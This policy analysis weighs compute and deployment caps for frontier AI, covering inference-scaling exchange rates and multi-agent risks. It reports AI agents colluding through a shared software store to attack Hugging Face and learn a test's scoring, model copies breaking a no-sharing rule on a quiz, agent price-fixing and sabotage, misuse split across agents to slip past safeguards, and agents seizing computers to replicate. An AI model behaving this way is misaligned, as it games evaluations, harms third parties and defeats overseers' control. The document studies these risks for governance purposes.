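The policy chapter applies the limit to "an AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)". Under this wording, two chats that never affect each other are separate systems, so the limit would apply to each chat on its own and a provider could run any number of them. Only instances that work together would count toward the same limit, and reaching it would take about ten million instances of the example model, all influencing the same output.

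The appendixes also offer an approximation that gives a different result. For a network running at a steady rate, they equate the inference compute rate with roughly the total speed of the cluster. By this measure, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would be at the limit even if it served only unrelated chats. At 30% utilisation, it could run about 3 million instances of the example model. The approximation is much easier to check, but the two measures differ enormously for ordinary commercial service, so an agreement would have to choose between them.

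Neither reading limits the total compute used by all copies of a model, so a provider that filled one cluster could run more copies in another. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which is enough for about 200 clusters at the limit if each chip counts as one H100.

The number of chips the limit would allow is also uncertain. A footnote in the policy chapter equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, so the full limit would be about 100,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s. That ten-to-one ratio makes sense only if the B200 figure is based on the chip's faster, low-precision arithmetic. If performance is measured in 16-bit arithmetic, the limit would allow about 40,000 B200s.

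Aguirre's other cap also covers inference, although it looks like a training cap. It limits the total compute that goes into any output, including both training the model and running it. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as Nesov guesses, that would leave 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a single output, which a system running at the speed limit would take 81 days to use up. The cap therefore also limits compute per task, but very loosely.

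Aguirre's proposal has no grandfathering. Its strictest risk tier prohibits training or deploying any model above either limit until states agree to lift the cap. When he published it in March 2025, no model had used 10²⁷ FLOP, so the rule would not have shut down any existing model. MIRI's training cap is a thousand times lower. If states combined it with Aguirre's rule on deployment, they would have to shut down today's leading models, which is a good reason to think that a low cap needs some form of grandfathering.

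Companies whose models stay below the limits would still have to report the computation used to train and operate any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, beginning with quarterly estimates. They could avoid the strictest liability for harm by staying at or below a tenth of each cap. Aguirre would also make deployment depend on capability. A model that is strong in two of autonomy, generality and intelligence would need an approved safety case, a documented argument that its risks are acceptably low. These requirements could cover a dangerous model that runs on too few chips to exceed the limit on computation per second. He admits that compute limits are crude and that, unless they are quite low, they are unlikely to prevent AI that could seriously disrupt society.

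*A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets a speed limit ten times lower, at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, with licensing from 10¹⁷. These figures come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who list them under processing speed and do not say whether they cover inference. If the limit applies to a data centre's hardware capacity, it would cover inference and allow about 10,000 H100s, the size of the earlier example cluster. If it applies only to training runs, it would not restrict existing models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier proposal by Miotti (2023), mainly bans developing AI above a compute threshold, which does not clarify whether the later limit covers inference. Until that is established, the 10¹⁹ figure is not a reliable precedent for a deployment limit.

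### Limits on hardware

A cap on chip supply limits inference indirectly. In Plan A, countries restrict their production of computing hardware and robots to fourfold growth per year. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a US cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents for 2032, about 250 times the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. At 30 instances per chip, as in the earlier example, that many H100-equivalents could run 150 billion instances.

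The cap could still bind, because the plan projects demand so high that permits become the main constraint on supply. Providers would then have to decide which models get the chips. They might choose newer and better models over a grandfathered one, but the cap would not require that. Under a strict training cap, the grandfathered model could get most of the hardware because no stronger models would be competing for it.

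Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would rather heavily restrict the supply of compute than build many new data centres, and thinks this might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. Koopmanschap and Barten list caps on chip production among the measures in MIRI's draft and in a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button". These measures are mainly meant to prevent prohibited training, and they could be followed by a short-term increase in inference. When a training cap takes effect, companies can switch their training chips to serving existing models, so use of those models could grow for some time even if chip production stopped.

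### The thresholds compared

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, and only four of them set thresholds. The table shows these four alongside Plan A.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Limit that could affect inference | Oversight starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | None on amount or speed | 10²² FLOP of training; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
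| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No speed limit | No separate threshold |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, if it covers inference | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP, including the compute spent on the output | 10²⁰ FLOP/s per connected system | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Plan A | All new runs at first, then a rising ceiling on capability | Fourfold annual growth in hardware production | All declared data centres |

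No proposal in the table combines a training cap low enough to require grandfathering existing models with a numerical limit on running them. The two proposals with the lowest fixed training caps have no speed limit, while the two that limit speed set their training caps at 10²⁷ FLOP, more compute than was used to train any known model.

### What the law counts

Existing law provides little precedent for limiting inference compute. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider then has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. None of these duties depends on how much compute the provider uses to run the model. Regulators do consider a model's reach when deciding whether to impose the extra duties, and the Act presumes a high impact on the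 market once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This threshold is closer to a measure of use, but it triggers duties and doesn't limit deployment.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required owners to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, the same figure as Aguirre's speed limit. But the order defined that capacity in terms of training AI, and it required only reports. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Aguirre's reporting rule would go beyond both laws by requiring companies to disclose the computation they use to run models as well as to train them.

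## Whether the number of running copies matters if the model does not change

The lack of quotas in these proposals and laws may be perfectly sensible. If a model is safe enough to run once, it might be safe enough to run a million times, because every copy has the same weights. The case for a limit runs as follows:

1. People accepted the model on evidence from a certain scale of use.
2. Some of its harms grow with the number of copies.
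3. Other harms appear only when many copies interact.
4. Therefore, keeping the risk at the accepted level requires a limit on how much the model runs.

The first premise is only partly true of grandfathered models. An agreement may leave a model in service because withdrawing it is impractical, not because anyone has judged it safe. Even a good safety record covers only the scale of use the model has reached so far.

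Evaluations before release typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A failure that happens once in ten million requests would almost certainly not show up in a test of 1,000, but at a billion requests a day it would happen about 100 times daily.

Developers can partly close this gap without deploying the model more widely. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refuses. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so developers can forecast the risk for a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method is useful but imprecise,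 and it assumes that real users send the same kinds of queries as the testers. It also treats each query separately, so it can't be used to predict what happens when copies interact.

### Harms that grow in proportion to use

Routine errors and attempts at misuse grow roughly in line with the number of requests. Displaced labour does too, at least at first, because a model that does twice as much work can replace about twice as many hours of human work. The speed of the change also matters. Ord calls the number of copies a key parameter because it affects how much impact a new model has on the day it is ready. A grandfathered model is already in service, but new chips could still multiply its use within a year or two, and a limit that rose slowly would give workers longer to adjust.

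For severe but rare failures, what matters is the chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues give it as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability that the first request produces the failure, and so on up to the last of n requests. Suppose the probability is one in a billion for every request, and the model handles a billion requests a day. The chance of at least one failure is then 63% per day. Halving the model's use would lower this to 39%, but over a week the chance would fall only from 99.9% to 97%. In this case, a limit mostly delays the first failure. If the probability were one in a trillion, halving use would cut the chance of a failure within a year from 31% to 17%, which is a real reduction.

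A harm that grows in proportion to use is a weak reason for a limit, because the benefits grow too. If a model does more good than harm overall when a million people use it, the same is probably true when two million do. The case for a limit is stronger when the harm grows faster than the benefit, or when the harm falls on people who get little of the benefit, such as workers who lose their jobs.

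### Harms that depend on many copies

Harm can grow faster than use if every copy makes the same mistake at the same time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents building a game independently picked the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. A single agent behaving the same way would probably have done little damage.

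The harm from a shared fault depends largely on where the copies work. A thousand copies managing one electricity grid could be more dangerous than a million helping people with unrelated office work, so a cap on the total number of copies would limit this harm poorly. Rules that require important systems to use several different models would address the problem more directly. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson similarly argues that the AI systems that monitor agents should always be different models from the agents, ideally from a different family, because whatever makes one copy misbehave could also affect the others.

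Copies can also cooperate in ways their developers have forbidden. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, gave between 2 and 128 copies of a model the same four-question quiz. Each copy had the answers to two of the questions and could post them on a shared wiki, but its instructions prohibited sharing answers or using anyone else's. The wiki had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could find an answer only by guessing the page's exact title. This often worked, because copies of one model tend to choose the same title.

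Across five models, copies that lacked an answer found and used a forbidden one an average of 17% of the time in groups of 2 and 56% of the time in groups of 128. The total number of violations grew even faster, by about 210 times for 64 times as many copies, because each additional copy also had answers to look for. At these rates, a game with 2 copies and 4 chances to cheat averages about 0.7 violations, and a game with 128 copies and 256 chances averages about 143.

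Much of this growth requires no change in how the copies behave. When more copies post answers, one of them is more likely to have used the title that another copy will guess. Tan and colleagues could predict the rate of cheating in groups of up to 16 from the behaviour of pairs, to within a median of 2 percentage points. But in groups of 32 or more, most models cheated more than predicted, so a developer who had tested only pairs would have underestimated the problem. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, posted more answers after seeing that many others had done so.

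The choice of model mattered at least as much as the number of copies. In groups of 128, the rate ranged from 13% for one model to 93% for another. Tan and colleagues tested copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of 16, and they never cheated when the instructions forbade it. The five models in the average are all fairly small and have downloadable weights, so the figures may not apply to the leading models that an agreement would grandfather.

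In other studies, the group size at which behaviour changes varies enormously. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated groups in which random pairs of agents earn points for choosing the same word. Larger groups became more likely to settle on one particular word, and above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on that word. That size ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. In one case, groups of six or more tended towards the word that individual agents had disfavoured. This supports the third premise, but in this simple game the result of a test above the threshold would also hold for every larger group.

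The proportion of copies that hold an opinion sometimes matters more than the total number of copies. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can adopt a majority position that they would not otherwise favour. In one simulation, a group of 50 agents switched its opinion after 35 agents with a fixed opinion were added, and it kept the new opinion after the 35 had left. On a different question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The tipping point is a proportion of the group, so an attacker would need more agents to sway a larger group. A cap on the total number of copies could therefore make the attack easier.

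Large groups may also be worse at coordinating. De Marzo (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that agents follow the majority less closely as a group grows, until they can no longer reach agreement. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of seeing a slight majority in a long list of opinions. If so, software that showed each agent a running tally could probably remove the limit. According to De Marzo, the group size at which agreement fails also rises exponentially with a model's language ability, so the limit offers little protection against the strongest models.

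Many of the changes found in experiments occur in very small groups. Anthropic observed price-fixing among three to eight agents and sabotage among three. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics in all 12 tasks. When asked how a bank could make more from its loans, a single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while a team scored 0.8 and 0.35. This was partly because agents with narrow roles did not consider the whole problem, and some ignored others who raised ethical concerns. The gap between teams and single agents was much smaller with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5.

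These groups are far smaller than any plausible quota for a widely used model. The cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier example could run 300,000 instances, enough for thousands of teams of the largest size that Tan and colleagues tested. Their evidence gives much stronger support for limiting how many copies can work together than for limiting the total number. The weakness of a limit on group size is that copies can connect without permission.

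### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of hacking ability that launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated this way and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how OpenAI's test was scored.

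A cap as high as the example's 300,000 instances would not have prevented this, because the attack used only tens of thousands of agents. A limit on service to customers would not have covered the attack either, because about 95% of the agents were running a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A deployment limit would have to cover a company's internal use as well to have any effect here.

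A very tight cap on the number of agents might have helped. Suppose OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, so that 4% of them ended up on the message board. If a cap had allowed only 1,000 agents and the same share had joined, there would have been about 40. That is enough to start a conversation, since only slightly more than 50 agents were exchanging messages in the first few hours. But far fewer agents would have been available to make the discoveries the attack depended on. One agent found working login details and, a day later, a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Another became able to run its own programs there. Hundreds of agents then built on these discoveries.

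METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the others. Under a cap of 1,000, the attack would probably have been smaller and slower, and it might not have happened. However, a cap on agents running at once would still have let OpenAI start new ones as others finished, and the messages stayed on the board. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with more of its computing budget left, and that agent later organised hundreds of others.

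Better isolation would have been a more direct remedy. OpenAI had also switched off its classifiers, the separate AI systems that detect misuse, to measure the agents' full hacking ability. METR did not investigate whether the classifiers would have prevented the attack but thinks they would probably have blocked many of the actions. METR's account has some weaknesses, because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents that made mistakes to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

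The incident could have been worse if the agents had used stolen computers to start more copies. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model this possibility with an equation from population biology:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

N agents make joint attempts to gain computers, and each attempt takes time τ. An attempt succeeds with probability p(N), which rises as more agents collaborate. Success adds κ new agents for each existing one, and a fraction μ of the agents drops out during each attempt. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, the population grows only if p(N) exceeds 20%. A group of 100 agents with a 10% chance of success would shrink, while a group of 10,000 with a 30% chance would grow, even though its individual agents are no more capable. If the agents worked separately, their chance of success would not depend on their number, so there would be no critical size above which the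 population starts to grow.

This is the best theoretical reason for an aggregate limit, because a provider can't be sure which of its agents will find a way to cooperate. But the model is deliberately simple, and its predictions are not numerical forecasts. It assumes that spare computers never run out and that large groups lose members at the same rate as small ones, although large groups may be easier to detect. Crawley and Tanaka suggest increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled environments and measuring their hacking ability at each step. An agreement could raise a grandfathered model's allowance in the same way, as tests with larger groups show acceptable results. Those results would stay valid for longer if the weights did not change, but new tools and software could still make them out of date.

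### Harms that one copy could cause

Some harms require hardly any deployment. A single conversation could give someone the missing step in making a biological weapon, and a single capable agent could break into an important computer system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on overseeing projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so that smaller activities can remain private. A serious caveat to that scope is that frontier AI may be dangerous without large-scale deployment. Ord makes the related point that someone with a stolen model who wants excellent performance on a few tasks, such as acquiring chemical or biological weapons, can use a lot of computation on each without running the model at scale.

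A quota is badly suited to a model that can cause a catastrophe in one conversation, and may even prevent harmless uses while leaving dangerous ones. If the quota made the model scarce and therefore expensive, a company translating millions of documents might give up, while a terrorist group could still afford a few thousand requests. Such a model should either be withdrawn from service or have strict controls on who may use it.

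### What a limit would cost

The main objection to a limit is that it would prevent useful work. Baker and colleagues expect advanced AI to improve education, medicine and research, and some of that work needs many copies. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about fluid flow. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 45 cooperating agents found 266 security flaws in open-source software, and the maintainers could then fix them. A limit would matter more under a training cap, because wider use of existing models would become one of the main ways to get more out of AI.

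A limit set somewhat above current use would not block any existing uses at first. As demand grew, it would block some uses, and the loss would depend on which ones. An agreement could exempt hospitals or reserve capacity for research, although every exemption would give other users a reason to claim that their work qualified. To justify these losses, the limit would also have to prevent large harms. Reducing the risk of runaway growth in the number of agents might justify delaying a medical discovery, but stopping one wave of fraudulent emails hardly would.

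Scarcity would also raise prices. Suppose users together would spend a billion dollars a month on a model, whatever the price per token. If that sum doubles while the number of tokens stays fixed, the price per token doubles too. The provider's running costs would not change, so the extra billion would be profit. Governments could sell the allowances and keep most of that money, but this would not help users who could no longer afford the model. According to Ord, inference scaling already gives richer users access to more capable AI, and OpenAI charges ten times as much for the versions of its models that use the most computation. A quota would add to this inequality unless the agreement reserved some capacity for people who can't pay.

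Whoever holds the quota would gain power as well as money. A company could use its allowance to favour its own products or, if the rules permitted, its own AI research. Allowances based on past use would favour the countries and companies that already run the most copies. Baker and colleagues warn that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same, since limiting only their own could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Power over AI is already unequal without a quota, though, because the owners of the most chips can run the most copies. A quota could reduce that inequality, but only if states agreed on how to divide it.

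### Safeguards on each use

Many of the harms above depend on what someone uses a model for, but a quota limits all uses alike. Safeguards can block harmful requests and let the rest through. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes classifiers that look for misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When they detect it, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over the conversation. Anthropic admits that the classifiers sometimes flag harmless requests, but this restricts users far less than a general limit would.

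For harms that grow in proportion to use, there is a strong case for safeguards. If classifiers miss 10% of harmful requests, lowering that to 1% reduces the harm by as much as cutting all use by 90%. If use then grew tenfold, the number of missed requests would return to its earlier level. But a developer who can keep improving the safeguards can hold the risk steady while use grows, so the conclusion in step 4 does not follow for this kind of harm.

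Safeguards are less reliable when no single request looks harmful. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to divide a spying campaign into innocent-looking tasks, which it gave to separate agents. Anderson cites this as evidence that safety checks on individual agents may fail for a group of agents. A quota on all use would not have stopped the campaign either, since a hacking group needs only a tiny share of a popular model's capacity. Monitoring that connects each customer's requests would have had a better chance of stopping it.

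The case for an aggregate limit is therefore strongest where agents cooperate without anyone's permission and safeguards are absent or fail. The Hugging Face attack met both conditions. A cap on OpenAI's hardware would have applied even with the classifiers switched off. To work, however, it would have had to limit the company to perhaps a few thousand agents, far fewer than it needs to serve its customers.

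## Whether more computation per task makes a training cap leaky

Without changing a model's weights, a provider can run more copies of it or use more compute on each task. Using more compute per task, called inference scaling, often lets the same model solve problems it would otherwise fail. A model's capability therefore depends on the compute used to run it as well as the compute used to train it. If more running compute can make up for less training compute, a cap on training alone does not cap capability.

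Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which might match a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by using 10,000 times more inference compute. Ansari makes the same argument and notes that, unlike other ways around a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model, this one needs no extra training. An inspector who monitored only training runs would therefore not detect it.

### New models below the cap and grandfathered models above it

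A developer could train a new model just below the cap and then use enough inference compute to match models trained above it. Caparelli Piochi calls this threshold decoupling in *The Inference Gap* and gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. But R1's success may owe more to efficient training than to extra inference, since both models reason at length before answering and OpenAI has not published o1's training compute.

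Grandfathered models raise a different problem. States accept such a model after seeing how it performs in tests and in ordinary use, but if somebody later uses much more computation per task, that evidence no longer shows what the model can do. Caparelli Piochi calls this evaluation staleness. It isn't a leak in the training cap, because the model was above the cap from the start. Under a strict cap, staleness is probably a more serious problem than leakage, because anyone who wanted the most capable AI available would start with the strongest model in service, not with a new one trained on a hundredth of the compute.

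### How extra compute improves results

The simplest method is to have the model write out more reasoning before it answers, which lets it break a problem into steps and notice its own mistakes. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that on some science and mathematics benchmarks, a model without the ability to reason this way would need ten times the training compute to do as well. When the reasoning no longer fits in the model's context window, software can replace the earlier part with a summary so the model can continue.

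Another method is to run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best answer. If the attempts are independent, the earlier formula for the chance of at least one failure also gives the chance of at least one success. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500.

Search is more selective. The program considers many possible next steps, uses the model to judge which look promising, and explores those further. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Its final network had a rating of 3,055 without search, about professional level. Search raised the rating to 5,185, far above any human player.

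Agent teams divide a large job among many instances, which work in parallel and share results. They can use far more compute on one task than a single instance could in the same time, but they need a way to avoid repeating or undoing each other's work.

All of these methods help most when answers are easy to check. In the 500-attempt example, the model almost certainly produces a correct answer, but it also produces about 495 wrong ones. A program that tests each answer can find the right one. Without such a test, the user has to guess, and picking the most common answer doesn't help if the model usually makes the same mistake. Checking also helps within a single long attempt, because an agent whose program crashes can see the error and fix it.

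An experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how much this feedback helps. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit multiple answers to questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Repeated submissions added 25 percentage points to the score when the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they did not.

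Extra compute therefore increases the danger from hacking more than the danger from new pathogens. A model can keep trying attacks until one works, because it is easy to check whether an attack got into the computer. Without a laboratory, it is much harder to check whether a new pathogen would spread, so a model can't keep trying designs until one succeeds.

### The exchange rate between training and inference

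Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson made the first broad estimate of how much training compute extra inference compute can replace in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023). For most language tasks, they expected 1 to 2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more inference compute to replace about 1 order of magnitude of training compute. They expected 2 to 3 to replace about 2 for tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts, and 5 to 6 to replace 3 to 4 when answers are easy to check and failures matter little. The ratio is therefore similar for checkable tasks and other tasks, but inference can replace much more training compute on checkable ones.

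Villalobos and Atkinson based these figures on five techniques. In repeated sampling for programming problems, 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference compute replaced 1 order of magnitude of training compute. For search in the board game Hex, the ratio was about 1.6 to 1 for weak players, and the tradeoff disappeared as play became perfect. Combining techniques usually gained less than the sum of their separate effects, and they expected total savings of no more than 2 to 3 orders of magnitude in most cases. Their work predates reasoning models, which already use thousands of tokens on a hard question, so part of those savings is used up before anyone gives such a model more inference compute.

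Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 analysis also covers reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla combined public benchmark results with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, grouped the models by training compute and number of tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. Ruiloba Portilla then found how many tokens models at each level of training compute need to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and concluded that increasing inference by about 1.4 orders of magnitude can replace one order of magnitude of training compute.

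The token counts printed in the analysis give a rate somewhat lower than 1.4. Models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The ratio is 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, while a rate of 1.4 would require a ratio of 25. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the same analysis found a rate of about 1.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, the compute for a single inference grows roughly with the square root of training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute would then use about a third as many FLOP per token, so generating 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times the compute. This matters when choosing between two models, but it matters less for a grandfathered model, because generating a hundred times as many tokens with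 the same model takes roughly a hundred times the compute, or somewhat more if the texts get very long.

The exchange rate gives a simple formula for the effect of running a model harder:

equivalent training compute = actual training compute × k^(1/r)

Here k is the factor by which compute per task increases, and r is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute needed to replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If r is 1.4, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and given 100 times the compute per task performs like one trained with about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The result depends heavily on r.

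| Estimate | Extra inference that replaces a factor of ten in training | What a 10²⁶ FLOP model would match at 100 times the compute per task |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Ruiloba Portilla, stated rate | 25 times | 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Ruiloba Portilla, printed token counts | 14 times | 5.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Ruiloba Portilla, long documents | 10 times | 10²⁸ FLOP |

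These figures apply only where the substitution works and the model has not reached a plateau. They also don't apply to tasks that depend on particular facts, since more reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

By the formula, a new model trained at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 2,900 times the compute per task to match Claude Fable 5 at the stated rate, or about 750 times at the rate from the printed counts. This assumes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as Nesov guesses. Both multiples are near or beyond the range in which more compute per task can usually make up for less training. By the same formula, Fable 5 with 100 times the compute per task would perform like a model trained with 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 16 times the compute of the largest known training run.

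### Where the gains stop

The strongest evidence against a serious leak is that extra compute per task often stops helping. Ord notes that performance tends to plateau after a few orders of magnitude of extra compute, and that getting past a plateau takes substantial research and engineering. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* also describes a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, over which inference compute can be traded for training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns on all four benchmarks and for models from every half-year period, although on most benchmarks newer models could use more tokens before their scores levelled off.

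Models with more training compute also scored higher at every token budget. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every level of reasoning effort. On SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which was easier for both models, the smaller one gained more. The comparison covers only two models, but it suggests that extra inference compute is the poorest substitute for training compute on the hardest tasks, where a leak in the cap would matter most.

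Ord and Ruiloba Portilla both conclude that training thresholds remain useful, partly because the models with the most training compute also benefit from extra inference. This is reassuring about new models below the cap but worrying about grandfathered models, because they have the most training compute.

The plateaus are less certain than they look. Ruiloba Portilla's benchmarks consist mostly of short questions with definite answers, and a score that approaches 100% has to level off. The curves compare different models at different token budgets, so a flat stretch doesn't prove that any single model has stopped improving. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, the method with the longest range in Epoch AI's estimates.

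McFadyen and colleagues avoided some of these problems by following individual models. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than published tests usually allow. The models could summarise their earlier work, continue from the summary and submit up to 999 answers.

| Benchmark | Increase in tokens per attempt | Average gain in percentage points | Still improving at the largest budget |
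|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | A few models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | Some models |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | None |

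The gains on the two programming tests are small partly because the comparison starts from their usual budgets, which are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. The FrontierMath result is shaky because it rests on 12 problems and the gains varied greatly between models.

Scores plateaued most clearly on HealthBench, where extra compute barely changed them, probably because the model had no good way to check whether its medical advice had improved. But in cybersecurity, where checking is easy, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on a set of 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

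AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that the success rate rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. Returns therefore diminish, since each further gain takes twice as many additional tokens as the last, but they do not plateau. AISI solved about 8% of its tasks only after raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at that limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60, which an ordinary criminal could easily afford.

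The effect on the length of task a model can handle is larger still. AISI estimates this as a time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon on AISI's hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI thinks performance on its simulated attacks would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

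The two bodies of evidence fit together if extra compute helps in two ways. On a short question, it allows more reasoning, which soon stops being useful. On a long task, it also allows the steps that the work requires, and a model with too few tokens has to stop before it finishes. AISI combined its own hacking tasks with software tasks from METR and found that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a person would need, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. Part of the gain at high token budgets therefore comes from ability that the model already had but couldn't show in a shorter test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of today's public models at up to 27 hours, for checkable tasks that a model completes half the time. A test that stops such a model after a few million tokens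 would miss much of what it can do.

AISI's results may overstate the danger in some respects. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, and scores on most benchmarks fell when they counted only the first or last submission. AISI also points to METR results which suggest that the gains may not continue for all software tasks. But newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, and the newest model tested dates from April 2026, so the models that an agreement would grandfather now could well gain more.

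None of these experiments measured an exchange rate for long tasks. Nobody knows, for instance, how much more inference compute a 10²⁵ FLOP model would need to finish The Last Ones as often as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. No amount might be enough, because a weak model can make mistakes faster than it corrects them. The oldest of the five models on that test levelled off at a low score despite a budget of 100 million tokens. The evidence for the formula is therefore strongest for short questions, where scores plateau early, and weakest for long tasks, where extra compute helps most.

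### Results from agent teams

Teams of agents now use budgets far beyond those in AISI's tests. In September 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check step by step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents wrote about six billion tokens, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

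Two months later, 1,000 agents using an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 produced a second proof in 28.7 hours. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that this proof took about two billion output tokens, a third as many as the first, without a researcher directing the work. The result does not isolate the effect of a larger team, because the model was newer and the agents started with 47 results proved in the first project. They also had a list of 60 statements to prove, which gave them a rough outline of the proof.

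The second proof would cost about $80,000 in output tokens at the list price of $40 per million in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), plus the cost of the tokens the agents read. That is too much for casual use, but small for a company or government with one important problem to solve, and more people will be able to afford it as prices fall.

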